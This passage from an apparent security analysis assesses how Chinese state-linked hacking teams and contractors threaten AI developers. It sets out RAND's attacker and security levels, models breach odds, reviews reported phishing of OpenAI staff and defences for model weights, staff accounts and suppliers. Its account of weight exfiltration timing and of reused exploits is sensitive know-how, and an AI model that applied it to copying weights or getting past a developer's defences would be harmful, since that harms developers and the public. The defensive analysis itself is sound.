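Anthropic has commercial and political reasons to publish such cases, which make its models look powerful and its monitoring look effective, and support its argument for stronger safeguards. The September report also accuses Chinese competitors of copying Claude's abilities. CrowdStrike and Microsoft sell protection against the attacks they describe. But a company gains little from admitting that spies used its product, so Anthropic's claim that these operations took place is more credible than its judgement of how much AI contributed.

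Hackers who use Claude may also be unrepresentative of hackers who use AI. Anthropic could see what GTG-1002 was doing because the group used a model that runs on Anthropic's own service. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Chinese models, mainly DeepSeek's, were the most common in the attackers' copies of ARTEX that analysts examined. Vapor Panda may have run such models on its own equipment, where no AI company could watch or ban it. Investigators can learn about such use only from what the hackers leave in victims' networks or on servers they fail to secure.

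## What the mix means for a hardened target such as an AI developer

An organisation that installs fixes quickly and protects its logins stops most ordinary contractors, and AI tools have so far increased the number of their attempts more than the quality. How much more the organisation should do depends on how many attempts it faces from each kind of team and how often they succeed. For a developer of the most advanced AI models, a single successful attack could be very damaging. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024) notes that a thief would need little more than the computing power to run the model, whereas training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

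### RAND's two scales

RAND sorts hacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop operations of the matching level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the attacker definitions from the 2024 report.

| Attacker level | Staff, time and budget for one operation | Typical attacker | Some measures at the matching security level |
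|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: regular updates, multi-factor authentication |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: physical login keys, weights stored only on servers, outside testing |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | SL3: few people with access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
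| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million | Standard operations by leading state groups | SL4: isolated weight storage, hardware limits on data leaving it, four layers |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, years of work, up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network for weights, eight layers |

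Operations at OC4 and OC5 can also draw on state resources, such as legal protection and communications interception. RAND estimates that the leading countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

The top of the scale is based more on expert opinion than on measurement. The roughly 30 specialists RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

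### Where the Chinese teams fit

RAND's levels are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can, but Chinese contractors do not fit this pattern well. i-Soon had about 100 staff, the headcount of an OC4 operation, and clients in the police and the MSS who could protect it from prosecution in China. But it allegedly charged at most $75,000 for each mailbox it hacked, and it could not write its own exploits. Its phishing of the Defense Intelligence Agency looks like OC2 work. QTFY had far more infrastructure, but a single installed fix stopped its attempt to hack NASA. OC2 to OC3 is a reasonable range for most ordinary contractors, though Chengdu 404 is near the top of that range or above it.

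The known operations of UNC5221 and Volt Typhoon look like OC4, because the groups repeatedly used new flaws and either stayed hidden for long periods or hid behind their own relay network. There is no clear public example of a Chinese OC5 operation, but such operations are the least likely to become public.

RAND grades operations rather than organisations, so the same team can run operations at several levels. A capable group that sends phishing emails to a thousand companies is running an OC2 operation against each of them. If its client asks it to target one particular company, that company may face an OC4 operation. A defender therefore needs to know how much a client would spend to reach it, as well as how good the client's hackers are.

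Grading attackers separately on each kind of resource avoids some of these problems. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes grades for technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The project concerns people who misuse AI models rather than people who steal them, but its list suits contractors better than a single scale does. i-Soon, for example, would score reasonably well on organisation and poorly on technical skill.

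Borrowed exploits also make the levels harder to tell apart. RAND notes that an additional operation costs a state far less than developing the tools, because the state can reuse them. A ministry that hands a contractor a finished exploit gives an OC2 operation a tool that only a much larger operation could have developed.

### The odds of at least one success

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success causes. A hypothetical company can show how the first three combine.

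Suppose 40 ordinary crews each try to break into the company five times a year, which makes 200 attempts, and elite teams try three times. If each attempt is independent and has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the results.

| Situation | 200 ordinary attempts | 3 elite attempts | Success by either |
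|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 0.5% each, 63% in total | 30% each, 66% in total | 87% |
| After hardening | 0.01% each, 2% in total | 10% each, 27% in total | 29% |
| After hardening, but ordinary crews receive a shared exploit | 1% each, 87% in total | 10% each, 27% in total | 90% |

Before hardening, the two kinds of team are about equally dangerous, because the ordinary crews make up for their low odds of success with many more attempts. Hardening divides the ordinary crews' odds by 50 and the elite teams' odds by three. The company is much safer, but nearly all of its remaining risk comes from the three elite attempts out of 203. Managers who judged security by the number of attacks blocked would learn almost nothing about that risk.

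A single exploit that passes from a good supplier to ordinary contractors undoes most of the benefit of hardening. Even an exploit that works one time in a hundred would probably get an attacker in over 200 attempts.

AI tools can change how many attempts hackers make as well as the odds that each succeeds. Suppose they let the ordinary crews make 2,000 attempts at the hardened company instead of 200, with the same odds for each. The crews' chance of at least one success would rise from 2 to 18 per cent. If AI let the elite teams make six attempts instead of three, their chance would rise from 27 to 47 per cent. The second change is plausible too, since CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a capable Chinese group using such a tool against high-value targets. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI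 did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. They advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

In this example, a success is a break-in that could let an intruder go on to reach the weights. RAND defines success similarly in its feasibility scores, as any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights. An ordinary crew that breaks in may not know where the weights are or how to move them out unnoticed, so its successes would be less likely than an elite team's to end in theft.

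### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula treats attempts as independent, but ordinary crews buy from the same suppliers and try the same published flaws, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the shared exploit appears in only one year out of ten. The hardened company's risk from ordinary crews is 87 per cent in that year and 2 per cent in each of the other nine, which averages about 10 per cent a year. Putting the average odds per attempt, 0.109 per cent, into the formula would give 20 per cent.

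The mistake overstates how often somebody gets in and hides how bad the worst year is. More than 80 per cent of the risk from ordinary crews comes from the exploit year, when the company should expect about two successful break-ins rather than one. The company gains more from preparing for that year than from reducing the tiny odds in the other nine. For instance, if it closed the flaw after the first 20 of the 200 attempts, the chance of a break-in that year would fall from 87 per cent to about 20 per cent.

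Elite attempts are linked in other ways. If all three relied on the same exploit, which would either work every time or fail every time against the company's systems, the chance of at least one success would be 10 per cent rather than 27. But a team may learn from failure. If its chance of success rose from 10 per cent on the first attempt to 20 on the second and 30 on the third, the chance of at least one success would be about 50 per cent.

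An ordinary crew that breaks into an AI developer in the hope of finding a buyer could sell its access to an elite team that knows how to use it. That would make ordinary crews more dangerous than their own skills suggest, so it is worth investigating a clumsy intrusion thoroughly even after evicting the intruder.

Nobody has measured these odds for a real AI developer. RAND's scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences, so an analyst cannot put them straight into the formula for a hardened one. The number of attempts is no easier to estimate. In Murray and colleagues' study, cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about how far AI would raise quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about how far it would raise the odds of success. An analyst should therefore try a range of values and focus on conclusions that hold for all of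 them. Conclusions about the elite teams' share of the risk after hardening usually hold, except when a shared exploit is circulating.

### Known attacks on AI developers

In October 2024 OpenAI disclosed that a group it suspected of working from China had sent phishing emails to its employees' personal and work addresses earlier that year. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help, and the attachment contained SugarGh0st, malware that gives an attacker control of a computer. OpenAI said its filters kept the messages sent to work addresses out of employees' inboxes.

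In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint had described a campaign that used the same malware, SugarGh0st. It found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation. The tools were ordinary, since SugarGh0st is a modified version of Gh0st RAT, the publicly available program that Hainan Xiandun also used. The attackers took more care in choosing whom to approach.

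More recent evidence covers technology companies in general. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in June that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of state groups' targeted intrusions against the technology sector. One Chinese group affected more than 340 American organisations by password spraying, or trying a few common passwords on a great many accounts. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers pose biggest espionage threat to tech firms, CrowdStrike says* (2026) gives the period as April 2025 to March 2026 and adds that CrowdStrike did not name the companies. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers mentioned a threat to the major AI laboratories and to smaller, specialised developers, but that is not evidence that anyone broke into one. The Chinese embassy dismissed the report.

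Some hackers get into a company by applying for a job there. CrowdStrike attributes 47 per cent of state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions, in which a person works inside the victim's systems, to a North Korean group that uses false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. This figure and the 58 per cent for China must measure different things, because they add up to more than 100. The North Korean scheme mainly earns money for the government, but an intelligence service could use the same method to get somebody hired at an AI developer.

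Competitors can also copy much of a model's ability without a break-in through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. CoinGeek's *Chinese hackers top threat to AI, IP tech firms* (2026) quotes a White House memorandum of April 2026 that accuses organisations based mainly in China of doing this on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Distillation requires access to the answers, so it is much less useful against an unreleased model, and a state that wants such a model's abilities has more reason to send hackers.

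Nearly all of this is ordinary work: phishing, guessed passwords, false job applications and fake customer accounts. Elite teams may also have attacked AI developers without anyone reporting it. OpenAI could report the 2024 emails because it caught them, but a successful theft of weights might go undetected. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

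The lack of public reports proves little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an elite team has broken into a leading AI developer in the past two years, and a 90 per cent chance that the public would not have heard about it if one had. Seeing no report should lower the analyst's estimate only to about 28 per cent. The starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as what Chinese intelligence wants and what its best teams have done to comparable companies. UNC5221's year-long stays in software companies are probably better evidence for this than the emails to OpenAI.

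### The developers' reported security levels

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* gives the fullest summary of the report. It quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' defences, as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former head of intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said they could do much more and should have to. Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem needed continued cooperation between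 companies and governments.

The word of two unnamed people is weak evidence for a claim about security reviews that outsiders cannot read, but Anthropic admitted much the same thing in an August risk report. The company said its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not think any leading AI developer had reached the required level. Anthropic may benefit from suggesting that its rivals are no safer, but it had little to gain from inventing a weakness of its own.

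RAND says its levels are a guide for security teams rather than a standard for certifying companies. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a developer is at SL3 or just below it. A company might also have several SL4 measures and still lack an SL2 measure. RAND stresses that strong protection against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

If the reported level is right, both companies should be able to stop most ordinary contractors, since SL3 is meant to withstand operations by ten professionals over several months. It is not meant to stop OC4 operations, and the known elite teams seem to be capable of those. Some of RAND's experts would still consider SL3 enough. Storm-0558's theft of a signing key from Microsoft is evidence against their view, because Microsoft has far more security staff than most companies, although it had also made avoidable mistakes.

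### Choices for model weights

The most useful step against ordinary contractors is to know where every copy of the model weights is. RAND recommends keeping the weights on a small number of monitored servers, encrypting them and banning copies on laptops. One forgotten copy on a badly protected test machine would let attackers steal the weights without getting past the other defences.

Against elite teams, a developer should assume that an intruder will get into its network, and should try to keep the weights from being stolen. Staff can query a model and run experiments through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a processor is using it, would help against an intruder who controls the server. In 2024, RAND's experts broadly agreed that it was valuable but thought it was not quite ready. Some of them said that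 weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the developer's hardware limits the data leaving the storage system to one megabit a second. Copying the whole model would take about 185 days. UNC5221 stayed in its victims' networks for an average of 393 days, so a team like that could finish. At a tenth of that speed, the copy would take about five years. Some of RAND's experts called such limits extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A limit helps most if it makes the theft take longer than the developer usually takes to find an intruder.

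This advantage disappears for the research methods behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. An employee can give one away in a single conversation, so the study recommends dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Its participants thought that spying through people was highly feasible for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5. Unlike the weights, a research method may be within an ordinary contractor's reach.

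Stronger protection slows research. UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of the Financial Times report, says that higher levels of security would require isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and fewer employees with access. Rosen warned that these measures would hurt the companies' competitiveness. For example, isolating the weights might cost a developer $50 million a year in equipment and lost time, and cut the annual chance of theft by ten percentage points. That would be worth doing if a theft would cost the developer more than $500 million. The developer's estimate of that loss will probably be too low for society, because it leaves out harm to everyone else.

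### Choices for staff accounts

Multi-factor authentication helped defeat phishing against the Commerce Department's trade agency in 2018. Physical login keys are even better because they work only with the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page gets nothing it can reuse. RAND expects them for sensitive access from SL2 up. Password spraying also fails against an account that requires such a key. Developers should extend this protection to employees' personal email, since the hackers who approached OpenAI's staff wrote to both work and personal addresses.

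These measures do less against an attacker who takes over a laptop after the employee has logged in, or against a malicious employee. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2, which is not designed to stop them. SL3 requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, as well as decoy files and accounts that legitimate staff have no reason to touch. Decoys can work even against a team with a zero-day, because the team still has to explore an unfamiliar network to find what it wants.

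Logs need the same protection as accounts. The State Department used detailed logs to discover Storm-0558. A developer should send its logs to a separate system that administrators of the original systems cannot alter, and keep them for longer than a patient intruder is likely to stay.

### Choices for suppliers

In the 2026 attack that Microsoft attributed to Storm-0940, the hackers signed in to many organisations with credentials they had stolen from ConnectWise, a supplier those organisations trusted. Installing security patches promptly would not have stopped them. An AI developer depends on cloud providers, chip makers, data-labelling firms, recruiters and the makers of hundreds of software products, and many of these will be easier to break into than the developer.

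Limiting suppliers' access is usually more practical than securing every supplier. If 50 suppliers could each reach the developer's sensitive systems and each had a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 40 per cent. If only five had such access, it would be about 5 per cent. These figures assume that breaches are independent, but suppliers that share software may be breached together.

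To stop ordinary contractors, a developer can remove old supplier accounts, limit the remaining ones to particular tasks and check that no forgotten portal is open to the internet. Elite teams, however, may tamper with a supplier's product before it arrives. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be about as secure as the developer. At SL5, nearly all software and hardware must come from the developer or an extremely reliable source. Few companies could do this without government help.

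Governments could share warnings too. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 specialists from industry, government and research. They ranked information sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI developers, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof device for storing weights eighth. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business. The case for sharing does not depend on those contributors, since the FBI alerted the utility in Littleton to Volt Typhoon, and Lumen later warned hundreds of organisations about the group's relay network.

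### When to assume an elite team

A developer cannot wait for proof that an elite team is targeting it, because proof may come years late or never. It also cannot install the strongest defences quickly. RAND expects some SL5 measures to take years, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may eventually need the highest levels to plan now for facilities, staff vetting and supplier checks. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national effort to reach SL5.

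Whether a developer plans for an elite team should therefore depend mainly on what the developer has. Leading countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a company whose models are among the world's best is a plausible target for one. Such a company should assume that an elite team has already been assigned to it. A smaller developer whose models Chinese companies can match has much less reason to assume this, unless it supplies a more important developer.

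Assuming an OC5 operation is more demanding, and a company should do so when it has something that a state would badly want and cannot easily get elsewhere. According to Gupta, American officials disclosed that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software able to break some encryption standards. The NSA called such discoveries a significant threat, though its joint statement with other officials said the danger was not immediate or widespread. A foreign intelligence service might want the method even more than the weights. A company should raise its security before it announces an ability like this, and preferably before many of its own staff know about it.

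Some events should also raise the estimate for companies that do not meet these conditions. These include a government warning, a zero-day attack on a similar company through a product the developer also uses, phishing aimed only at the few people with access to weights, and an intruder who returns by a different route after eviction. A rise in phishing or automated scans is not a useful sign, because ordinary contractors produce most of that traffic. A fall is not reassuring either, because an elite team that already has access has no reason to generate it.
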